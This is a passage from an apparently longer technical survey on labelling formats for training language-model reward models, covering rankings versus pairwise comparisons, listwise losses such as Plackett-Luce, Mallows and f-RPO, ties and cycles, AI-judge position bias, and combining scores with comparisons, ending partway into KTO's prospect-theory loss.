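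Suppose all the responses are equally good. In a choice among $m$ of them, each wins with probability $1/m$, and the choice gives information $\frac{1}{m}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$ about each response's reward. Over all $m$ responses that adds up to $1-\frac{1}{m}$, which is 0.5 for a single comparison. A ranking consists of choices among $K$ responses, then $K-1$, down to 2, so its total is

$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right) = K - H_K, \qquad H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K.$$

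Dividing by 0.5 converts the total into independent comparisons spread evenly over the pairs.

| Label | Pairs it implies | Comparisons it is worth | The same, per response read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Best of four | 3 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Top two of four, in order | 5 | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| Ranking of four | 6 | 3.8 | 0.96 |
| Best of nine | 8 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| Ranking of nine | 36 | 12.3 | 1.37 |

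Picking only the best response always gives less information than two pairwise comparisons, however many responses the annotator reads. A full ranking of four responses gives almost twice as much information per response read as a comparison does. But sorting takes time in addition to reading, so a ranking of four gives more information per minute only if it takes less than 3.8 times as long as a comparison. A pilot can measure how long each takes.

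The figures change moderately when the responses are unequal. For A, B, C and D, the ranking's total information falls from 1.92 to 1.31, but comparisons between these responses also become less informative, so the ranking gives about as much information as 4.5 average comparisons.

Saha and Gopalan reached a similar conclusion for a different task. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, studied an algorithm that must rank $n$ items. In each round it chooses a set of $k$ items and receives feedback that follows the Plackett-Luce model. It may misorder only items whose weights (the exponentials of their rewards) differ by less than $\epsilon$, and it may fail with probability at most $\delta$. If it sees only the winner of each set, the number of rounds it needs is of the order of

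$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{n}{\delta},$$

whatever the size of the sets. Showing larger sets therefore brings no improvement over pairs beyond a constant factor. If the algorithm sees the top $m$ items in order, it needs $m$ times fewer rounds. The Fisher figures fit this pattern, since the best of any set is worth less than 2 comparisons and the top $m$ less than $2m$.

All these values assume that the Plackett-Luce model describes annotators correctly. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, point out an implausible consequence of the model. Pairs with no response in common are independent under it, so the order of A and B in a ranking reveals nothing about the noise in the order of C and D. A list with many copies of A and B would then give many independent comparisons of the two, although one person is unlikely to judge each pair of copies afresh.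 Annotators' tastes also violate this independence. Someone who likes short answers will move every short response up the list, and the ranking will look like more evidence for brevity than one person's taste can provide. A team that needs to average over tastes may do better with comparisons from several annotators than with a long ranking from one.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Many teams convert rankings into pairs because most training code takes pairs as input. The best-known example is InstructGPT, for which labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained its reward model on all the implied pairs, up to 36 per prompt.

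When they shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model could train on the same text in eight separate updates. They instead put all the pairs from one prompt in a single batch element, so the model scored each response once and reused the score in every pair. This prevented the overfitting and cut the computation for nine responses from 36 passes through the model to nine.

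Their loss also divided by the number of pairs in each ranking, so every prompt counted equally. A ranking of nine responses therefore has the same weight as a ranking of four, although it holds about 3.2 times as much information. Without the division it would have six times the weight, so neither choice weights rankings exactly in proportion to their information.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares fitting a reward model with the full-ranking loss and with the split-pair loss. It assumes that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a linear function of known features. Under these assumptions, the estimates from both losses converge to the true rewards, but those from the full-ranking loss have lower variance in large samples. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings, the full-ranking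 loss had lower error with four responses per ranking, and its advantage was larger with nine.

The difference is small for short lists. Their variance formulas imply that, for equally good responses, splitting a ranking of four into pairs keeps 94% of its information, equivalent to 3.6 independent comparisons. Splitting a ranking of nine keeps 88%, equivalent to 10.8. A team with an existing pairwise reward-model pipeline therefore loses little by splitting rankings, provided it keeps each prompt's pairs together.

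Splitting rankings into pairs does more damage to estimates of uncertainty. Software that treats the six pairs from a ranking of four as independent understates the variance of the estimated rewards by 40%, and by 70% for the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine. This matters if the team uses that uncertainty to decide what to label next or when to stop.

### Listwise training on the same responses

The experiments on listwise training mostly use direct losses, and their labels come from reward models instead of people. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) generated five responses to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on different parts of each ranking.

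Besides the Plackett-Luce loss, they tested a loss based on a Mallows model, which uses only the order of the responses. In this model, each step down the true order multiplies a response's chance of being picked by the same factor, regardless of the difference in quality. This loss gives little weight to a pair that the policy orders very differently from the label, which limits the harm from wrong labels.

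The table gives win rates in per cent. The last two columns are for the same Arena-Hard test with two different AI judges.

| Loss and label | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | – |
| Plackett-Luce, best only | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
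| Plackett-Luce, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows, best and worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Mallows, best only | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

Tang and Feng conclude that ranked feedback improves alignment, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. The Plackett-Luce loss beats DPO by 7 to 8 points on raw AlpacaEval and by about 3 on Arena-Hard with the first judge. It has no such advantage on length-corrected AlpacaEval, or when GPT-5-mini judges Arena-Hard. The Mallows loss achieves most of its raw gain with a single pair per prompt, so that part comes from the loss and not from the ranking. With GPT-5-mini as judge, the Mallows loss did best when trained on pairs, though the margins of error, about two points, overlap.

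Ranking more of the list didn't help consistently either. With the Mallows loss, the length-controlled score was 39.2 for the best response only, 42.0 for the top two, 41.1 for the top three and 39.9 for the complete order. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower ranks are noisier. Another possible explanation is how the loss changes the log-ratios in the first update. The next table shows how each loss initially pushes the log-ratios of four ranked responses, with the pushes scaled so that the upward ones add up to 1.

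| Loss | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Plackett-Luce, full ranking | 0.64 | 0.36 | −0.07 | −0.93 |
| Mallows, any depth | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

At the start of training, the Mallows loss lowers the probability of the second-best response as much as that of the worst, even if the annotator ranked all four. The ranks below the best response affect training only once the responses' log-ratios differ.

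The poor result for DPO on all pairs has at least two plausible causes. First, training took 11.5 hours, compared with 1.5 for the best-and-worst pairs, and reused the same responses many times, as in the InstructGPT runs that overfitted. Second, three of the seven pairs per prompt had the second-best response as the winner, and Pan and colleagues found that DPO depends heavily on the winning response being excellent.

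### Divergence-based losses

In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) tested pairwise training more fairly. They matched the number of training steps and gave DPO batches of ten pairs, the number of pairs in a ranking of five responses. They also introduced f-RPO, a family of losses that treat the responses in a ranking as samples from two distributions, one weighted towards high ranks and the other towards low ranks, and train the policy to distinguish them. The losses differ in how they measure the distance between the distributions.

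One member uses total variation, which is half the total absolute difference between two sets of probabilities. For the ranking A, B, C, D, its loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big(0.50\,s_A + 0.25\,s_B - 0.11\,s_C - 0.64\,s_D\big), \qquad s_y = \sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(x,y)\big).$$

The initial gradient is close to that of the Plackett-Luce loss. But each term depends on one response's own log-ratio, so any fall in A's probability raises the loss, unlike in DPO. The logistic function also flattens, so responses that the policy has already moved far from the reference model have little further influence.

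The researchers trained on 1,675 prompts and measured how well each policy's probabilities ordered five held-out responses. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the reward model's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
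| Plackett-Luce | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

With the steps matched, the Plackett-Luce loss improves on pairs by only 0.005 to 0.013, and for the 1.5B model the difference is about as large as its standard error. The f-RPO losses do clearly better, and they also produced better text than the other ranked losses. On AlpacaEval prompts, the total-variation version of the 1.5B model won 81% of comparisons with the untrained model, against 59% for the Mallows loss and 57% for Plackett-Luce. For Llama 8B, the win rates were 55%, 51% and 49%. These win rates aren't corrected for length, and they don't include pairwise DPO. The comparison with pairs covers only DPO, so it doesn't show how much of f-RPO's gain comes from the ranking. A run of f-RPO on pairs from the same rankings would show this, since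 f-RPO also works with two responses.

When every method uses the same labelled responses, the gain from replacing pairs with a Plackett-Luce ranking is small or depends on the judge. The larger gains come when the loss function changes. These results are consistent with the information calculation, which concerns noisy human labels. A reward model always returns the same order for the same five responses, so its labels have no random error for the extra pairs to average out.

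Both experiments also kept the prompts fixed, so they don't show how to divide a labelling budget between prompts and responses per prompt. A team with a budget for 10,000 labelled responses could rank five responses to each of 2,000 prompts or compare two responses to each of 5,000. The rankings give more information per response, while the pairs cover more kinds of question. Tang and Feng found that their Mallows loss on the top two matched DPO with only about 40% of the prompts, but that comparison changed both the loss and the label. Until somebody tests both options with the same loss, rankings are easiest to justify where prompts are scarce or take long to read, such as questions about a long document.

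### Careless middle ranks

Annotators can often spot the best and worst responses quickly and then order the rest with little thought. Longer lists make this more tempting. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to limit rankings to seven options.

Lists with a known order can reveal the problem. In *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) asked 1,152 online workers about sets of four or five countries, films or paintings, which had a true order by population, earnings or auction price. They shuffled each list before showing it, and ended with a quiz in which workers had to identify one of their own earlier answers. *SP-Rank* scored full rankings by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

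A labelling team can build similar lists by inserting one, two and three errors into separate copies of a good response. It should calculate accuracy separately for the middle pair, because the overall tau can be good even when the middle ranks are random. It should also check whether an annotator's rankings tend to follow the order of the responses on the screen.

If the middle ranks are unreliable, the rest of the label is still usable. For the ranking A, B, C, D, the loss can use the probability that A comes first and D last, which is the sum of the probabilities of the two orders that fit, 29% and 19%. This drops the comparison between B and C and keeps the other five pairs.

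### Ties

A strict ranking forces annotators to order responses they find equally good. Reward models also produce ties. In Haldar and colleagues' data, 444 of 3,854 lists contained two identical scores, partly because the reward model ran at low numerical precision. They removed these lists and every list in which neighbouring scores differed by less than 0.5 points, which left 2,279. Their results therefore come from lists with a clear order, and a team that labels ordinary responses should expect weaker results.

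To find forced ties, the team can have annotators rank a sample of lists again with the responses shown in a different order. Adjacent responses that swap places about half the time are effectively tied. If there are many such ties, the form should allow equal ranks. The team can then split each ranking into pairs and label the tied pairs 0.5, as with ties between two responses.

### Cycles

One person's ranking can't contain a cycle, so the format hides any cycle in the group's preferences. Suppose three annotators rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Plackett-Luce fit would give all three responses the same reward, just as it would if nobody had any preference.

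One can test whether a single reward scale fits the preferences by collecting separate comparisons of all three pairs in a sample of triples and counting the cycles. Some cycles will occur by chance. Independent Bradley-Terry labels form a cycle 17% of the time with the true rewards of A, B and C, and 25% of the time when all three rewards are equal. Only a count well above what the fitted model predicts is evidence against a single scale.

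If cycles are common, the team can look for groups of users who want different things and train on their preferences separately. Wang and colleagues analyse another goal, the von Neumann winner, which is a policy, possibly a random mixture of responses, that annotators prefer to any other policy at least half the time. In the example with three annotators, this policy gives each response a third of the time.

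### Inconsistent AI judges

An AI judge that reads a whole list may favour responses because of their position. To test this, the team can submit the same four responses several times in random order. A judge without position bias gives the response shown first an average rank of 2.5. If the average is 2.1, the judge favours whatever comes first. The team should also calculate Kendall's tau between repeated rankings of the same list, because a judge without position bias can still change its rankings at random.

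Averaging each response's rank over several shuffles removes most of the position bias but requires more calls to the judge. In both training experiments, a reward model scored each response separately, which avoided this bias.

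## Scoring responses one at a time, and combining scores with comparisons

A ranking of four responses shows which is best, but not whether the best one is good. A score is meant to show this, because it should mean the same thing regardless of the policy's other responses. In practice, scores often don't meet this standard, so several recent methods combine them with comparisons.

### Regression reward models

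Scales for model responses usually have between five and ten points. The simplest way to train on them is regression, in which the reward model learns to predict the score $s$ itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y,\,s)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y) - s\big)^2\Big]$$

The loss is lowest when the model predicts the average score that annotators would give. If half of them would give a response 5 and half would give it 1, the model learns to output 3.

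A regression model trained on scores gives its output in the units of the scale. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained regression models on scores from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), and the predictions typically stayed in that range. Their best Bradley-Terry model gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one in its pair. A team can therefore discard every response that the regression model scores below 3, but with the Bradley-Terry model it has to compare each response with others to the same prompt.

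Regression also treats every step on the scale as equally large. A model that reproduces the leap-year scores therefore assigns the same value to the improvement from C to B as to the improvement from B to A, although the true gain is half as large.

### Different standards, saturation and drift

Suppose a strict annotator gives A a 4 and a lenient annotator gives B a 5. A regression model will learn that B is better. The usual correction is to normalise each annotator's scores, using that person's mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$:

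$$z = \frac{s - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}$$

If the strict annotator averages 2.8 and the lenient one 4.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.8, A's score becomes 1.5 and B's becomes 1.0, which puts A back above B. This works only if both annotators saw responses of similar quality. If one of them labelled all the medical prompts, and the policy is weak on medicine, normalising erases that weakness from the data. Teams should therefore assign responses to annotators at random. Normalising also corrects only for differences in annotators' averages and spreads, and Wang and Shah found that real differences between annotators are more complicated.

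A model trained to combine scores can need fewer annotators than averaging does. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, had 39 people answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then predicted the answers of about half the people from those of the rest. With five-point answers, a trained model needed about 44% fewer people than a regularised average to reach the same accuracy. With binary answers it had almost no advantage. To predict what share of people will score an item 3 or lower, averaging uses only whether each score is 3 or lower, whereas a trained model can also use how far each score is from 3. The same people answered every question, so a team would need a stable panel of annotators to use the method.

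Scores also bunch up near the top of the scale. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover had people rate responses from a small model, Alpaca-7B, on a scale from 1 to 7. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, and a large share received a 7. When two responses both get the top score, the data can't show which is better, even if they differ greatly. This matters most for DPO, which depends on finding excellent winning responses.

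Written descriptions of each level help with both problems. Bansal and colleagues told their AI annotator to give a 1 to a response that was useless or possibly damaging and a 7 to one that it could not think how to improve. They left the five levels in between undefined, and the top score depended on how much the annotator knew. For questions like the leap-year one, a team could reserve 5 for a correct answer that explains the purpose of the extra day, 4 for one that is correct but incomplete, 3 for one that is mostly correct with a minor error, 2 for one with a serious error, and 1 for one that gets the main point wrong. If most responses then earn a 5, the scale needs another level at the top.

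Annotators' standards can also drift. After reading hundreds of good responses, they may start giving a 4 to responses they would once have given a 5. To detect this, a team can include the same set of about 30 responses in every batch. If the average score for this set falls from 3.4 in the first week to 3.1 in the fifth, the annotators have become stricter by 0.3 points, and the team can add that amount back to the later scores or retrain the annotators. The repeated responses should go to annotators who haven't seen them, since people may remember their earlier scores.

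### How often scores and comparisons disagree

Bansal and colleagues also collected direct comparisons of the responses that their annotators had scored. They converted the scores into preferences and found that the two formats disagreed on 59.4% of 500 pairs judged by people and 58% of 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5. Both formats allowed ties, and most of the disagreements involved a tie.

| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5 |
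|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in scores, winner in comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Winner in scores, tie in comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats produced opposite winners on only one in seven human-judged pairs. But among the pairs where both produced a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time.

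Some of this inconsistency is ordinary disagreement between people, because one group of 13 annotators gave the scores and another group of 13 made the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison format by counting a match as 1 and a tie against a winner as half. A single annotator agreed with the consensus of three others 62.7% of the time. The same rule applied to the table gives 63% agreement between scores and comparisons. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the table uses the combined labels of three people in each format, but they suggest that noise could explain much of the human inconsistency. Noise is a weaker explanation for GPT-3.5's inconsistency, because the model gave both sets of labels at a setting that makes its output nearly deterministic.

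The evidence on which qualities each format favours is contradictory. According to the paper's abstract, people gave higher scores to denser responses but preferred accuracy when comparing. Its first detailed example shows the reverse. The task was to write a question with a blank in it, and neither response did. Annotators who compared the two preferred the longer and denser one, which one of them found less boring. Annotators who scored them gave that response a 2 for breaking the instructions and the other a 4. The written explanations suggest that scorers check a response against the instructions, while people comparing two responses concentrate on the differences between them. This interpretation is plausible but rests on a handful of examples.

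### Evaluation favours the format used in training

The choice of format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. People judged the chosen responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two or by scoring each one separately. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

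| Reward model trained on | Judged by comparisons | Judged by scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | +5.3 | +5.0 |
| Comparisons | +11.2 | +4.3 |

Comparisons would look like much better training data than scores to a team that evaluated with comparisons, but almost no better to one that evaluated with scores. Ties may be part of the reason the gap shrinks, because scores produce more of them and each counts as half a win, but ties can't reverse a ranking.

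The order did reverse clearly when GPT-3.5 was the judge and the reward models used a different architecture. The score-trained model won by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 scored the responses, and the comparison-trained model won by 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 compared them. The reversal remained when both reward models used the same pairwise loss, so it comes from the labels and not from regression. GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so each reward model had learned the judge's tendencies in one format. A team comparing two formats should therefore evaluate in both and add a measure that uses neither, such as the number of factual errors.

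### AI judges asked for scores or comparisons

Later work has found that AI judges have different weaknesses in the two formats. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that giving the worse response irrelevant features that a judge favors flipped about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of preferences based on scores. One likely reason is that any visible difference can decide a close comparison, whereas a small bias may not change a score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites studies in which comparisons agreed better with people but were more biased towards wordiness and tone. It also warns that text written to deceive a judge fools scoring more easily than comparison.

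Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to judge 29 closely matched pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. The judges' own scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can produce a winner even when the preference is weak or non-existent. The small score gaps could also be due to saturation, since the responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room for the scores to differ. For half of the pairs, no more than about 5% of the verdicts were in the minority. A stable choice between equally scored responses could reflect a real difference that the scale is too coarse to record, or a consistent bias, and repeating the question can't distinguish between the two.

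Comparing responses may help AI judges mostly by improving their calibration. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that AI reviewers matched human scores better when they compared papers, but this advantage disappeared after a correction for where each method placed its scores on the scale, and comparing did not put the papers in a better order. A team whose AI scores bunch together could therefore first try recalibrating them against a few hundred human labels. *FairJudge* (2026) rewards a judge during training for giving scores and comparisons that agree, though judgments that agree can still be wrong.

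### HelpSteer2-Preference: the two formats on the same responses

Most studies of the two formats use different prompts, responses or annotators for each. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia avoided this by collecting both kinds of label from the same people on the same pairs. For each prompt, three to five annotators first scored two responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which response was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They couldn't declare a tie, though they could mark both responses as invalid.

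Annotators agreed only moderately on the direction and strength of these preferences, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three differed widely, and dropped another 22% whose average rounded to no preference. This raised kappa to 0.878, mostly because the procedure removes disagreement, so 0.489 is the better guide to what a new team should expect. The final dataset had 6,766 training pairs and 352 validation pairs.

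The two formats agreed far better than in Bansal and colleagues' study. Preference strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Having the same annotators give both labels removes one source of disagreement between the formats, but it may also hide some, since a person who has just given two responses a 4 and a 3 will probably prefer the first. Even so, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had equal helpfulness scores, so direct comparisons recorded differences that the five-point scale missed.

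Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
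| Helpfulness regression, then Bradley-Terry with a margin | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The weighted loss multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = -\,m\,\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

As before, $\Delta$ is the model's reward gap. The effect is the same as copying a "much better" pair three times into the dataset. The next table shows how strongly each loss widens the gap when the annotator chose "much better".

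| Current gap $\Delta$ | Plain | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (badly wrong) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 3 (clearly right) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The weighted loss mainly corrects serious mistakes and has little effect once the order is clearly right, whereas the margin continues to widen the gap between the rewards. Weighting can also change which response gets the higher reward. If 60% of labels call one response slightly better (weight 1) and 40% call the other much better (weight 3), the total weights are 0.6 and 1.2, so the second response gets the higher reward.

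### Why the gaps are small

Regression and weighted Bradley-Terry differ by only 0.3 points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. The two sets of labels have a correlation of 0.90, so a large gap would have been surprising. RewardBench also can't resolve a gap this small, because it has 2,985 tasks and an accuracy near 93% therefore has a standard error of about half a point. For every row, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates and several checkpoints and reported the one that scored best on RewardBench, so each figure is partly due to luck. When they removed 42 prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, the combined model's score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, a larger change than the difference between the formats.

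Cleaning the data mattered more. Keeping the pairs on which annotators disagreed lowered the combined model's performance by 1.0 point, and using all the annotations instead of the three most similar ones lowered it by another 0.4.

The improvement to 93.7 probably came from the direct comparisons, because the model reached only 92.9, no better than regression alone, when the second stage used pairs made from the scores. The difference was larger when Wang and colleagues trained a policy with DPO.

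| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO on direct comparisons | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO on pairs made from scores | 32.6 | 47.7 |

Training on pairs made from scores made the policy worse on both tests. Training on direct comparisons gave results 5 to 8 points better, but it didn't improve the Arena-Hard result either. A team that plans to use DPO should therefore collect comparisons rather than count on converting scores later.

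### Treating a score as a comparison with a threshold

Training in two stages is one way to combine the formats. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, instead fit both kinds of label at once. Their model, SCoRa, treats a score as a comparison between the response and an imaginary response at a threshold $t$. If $u$ is the answer to a comparison and $s$ is a score, both centred on zero, then

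$$P(u) \propto f(u)\,e^{\,u\,(r_1 - r_2)}, \qquad P(s) \propto g(s)\,e^{\,s\,(r - t)}.$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ specify which answers are possible and how common each would be if the exponent were zero. If the only answers are +½ and −½ and both would be equally common, the first formula is the Bradley-Terry model and the second is the good-or-bad mark described earlier. On a five-point scale, $s$ runs from −2 to 2. If the threshold is zero and $g$ is the same for all five scores, B gets the top score 64% of the time and A gets it 86% of the time, so the model reproduces saturation.

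SCoRa learns the threshold along with the rewards. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave one constant per prompt unknown, but scores can determine it if annotators apply the same threshold to every prompt. Fageot and colleagues proved that the best fit is unique, that raising a response's score never lowers its estimated reward relative to the threshold, and that one wrong label on a bounded scale has a limited effect. These proofs cover rewards that are linear in known features. A team can still train a neural reward model on the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the scores and comparisons, but the guarantees no longer apply.

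In simulations by Fageot and colleagues with 100 items, equal costs and randomly chosen pairs, mixing scores and comparisons gave no benefit. Scores alone, comparisons alone and an even mix recovered the true values about equally well, with comparisons slightly ahead. Mixing did better than either format alone when the researchers made comparisons cost three or eight times as much as scores, gave the most weight to errors on the best items, made a few items far better than the rest, and used scores collected first to choose which items to compare. In the case most favourable to mixing, either format alone reached a correlation of about 0.6 with the true values, while any mix that gave each format at least 10% of the budget reached about 0.9.

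That case overstates what a labelling team would gain. The budget in that case would allow 1,000 scores per item. The comparison-only version also had no scores to guide it and chose its pairs at random, so some of the advantage comes from choosing pairs well rather than from mixing formats.

### Finding the best few responses

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, made a fairer test by letting the comparison-only version choose its pairs adaptively too. Their algorithm looks for the best few of up to 160 items. At each step it requests the label that it estimates will most reduce the expected loss from mistakes around the cutoff, per unit of labeling cost. Near the end of the budget it considers only whether the next label could improve the final selection.

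In simulations, good-or-bad marks were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. The algorithm spent the first half of the budget mostly on marks, first across all the items and then on the better ones, and gradually switched to comparing items near the cutoff. Marks alone had 1.3 to 16 times the loss of this mixed method. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mix when a comparison cost twice as much as a mark. When it cost three times as much, the loss grew by 57–167% for comparisons alone and by 43–88% for the mix. A fixed rule of marks for the first half of the budget and comparisons for the second was worse than the full algorithm in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%, but it is much easier to run.

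### A budget of 24 minutes

An example shows why it matters how long a comparison takes relative to a score. A team has eight responses to one prompt and wants to use the best one as the winner in a DPO pair. Two are excellent and differ in reward by 1, but both always score 5. The other six are clearly worse, and for each of them, one score or one comparison with an excellent response is enough to show this. Each score takes one minute.

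Scores alone cannot separate the top two responses, so the team picks the better one half the time. With comparisons alone, the team needs at least six comparisons to eliminate the six weak responses and can use the rest on the top two. If it first spends eight minutes scoring all eight responses, it can spend the other 16 minutes comparing the top two. Each comparison of the top two is right 73% of the time, and the team picks the response that wins most of them.

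| Time per comparison | Comparisons only, at best | Scores first, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 97% |
| 2 minutes | 88% | 91% |
| 3 minutes | 73% | 88% |

Scoring first is faster here if a comparison takes more than 1.33 times as long as a score, because eight scores then take less time than six comparisons. Real scores are noisier, so a team needs more of them to eliminate the weak responses. This raises the break-even ratio, which was around two in Goldberger and Rudi's simulations.

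Mixing is therefore worthwhile when comparisons cost at least two to three times as much as scores, only the best responses matter, and the scores decide which pairs to compare. Reading two responses takes about twice as long as reading one, so many labelling projects will be close to break-even. However, a comparison adds little time when annotators have just scored the same responses, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, because they have already read them.

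### Using scores to anchor a ranking

A team may also need both a reliable ranking and an absolute score for each response, for example to keep only the responses above a fixed standard. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, both by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. The experts agreed more closely on rankings based on comparisons than on rankings based on scores, with a Kendall's $W$ of 0.795 against 0.697 (1 means identical rankings). They made 12 times as many comparisons as scores, but the advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the numbers.

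They then used as anchors the paintings on which the experts' scores agreed closely. The comparisons gave each painting a quality $q$ in arbitrary units, with the anchors held near their scores, and a logistic curve converted $q$ to the five-point scale:

$$\hat{s} = 1 + 4\,\sigma(a\,q + b)$$

The anchors determine $a$ and $b$. In the leap-year example, suppose that comparisons have established the reward differences and that annotators agree on average scores of 4 for B and 1.5 for D. The curve through those two points gives A a score of 4.7 and C a score of 3.3, although nobody scored either response. With anchors, two ways of fitting the comparisons gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without anchors. Because both fits used the same anchors, the smaller difference shows that the scores are stable but doesn't show that they are accurate.

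All three methods assume that scores and comparisons measure the same quality. A team can check this by fitting one set of rewards to the scores and another to the comparisons, then looking at where they differ. If long responses do systematically better in one set than in the other, a joint fit will produce a compromise that depends on how many labels of each kind the team bought. The team should then decide which format treats length correctly and use the other only where the two agree.

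## Training on unpaired good-or-bad labels

The simplest score has two values, good and bad. DPO can't train on these labels alone, so *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduced a loss that can use them, which draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles.

### From gambles to a training loss

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what certain sum they would accept instead of a gamble, and in 1992 described the answers with a value function:

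$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z-z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0-z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the outcome in dollars, $z_0$ is the reference point, and 0.88 and 2.25 are the median values across people. The exponent produces diminishing sensitivity, so a \$200 gain is worth only 1.84 times as much as a \$100 gain. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion. With these values, a person would risk \$100 on a coin toss only if they could win more than about \$251.

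Ethayarajh and colleagues turned this into a loss in four steps:

1. They replaced dollars with the log-ratio $h_\theta(x,y)$.
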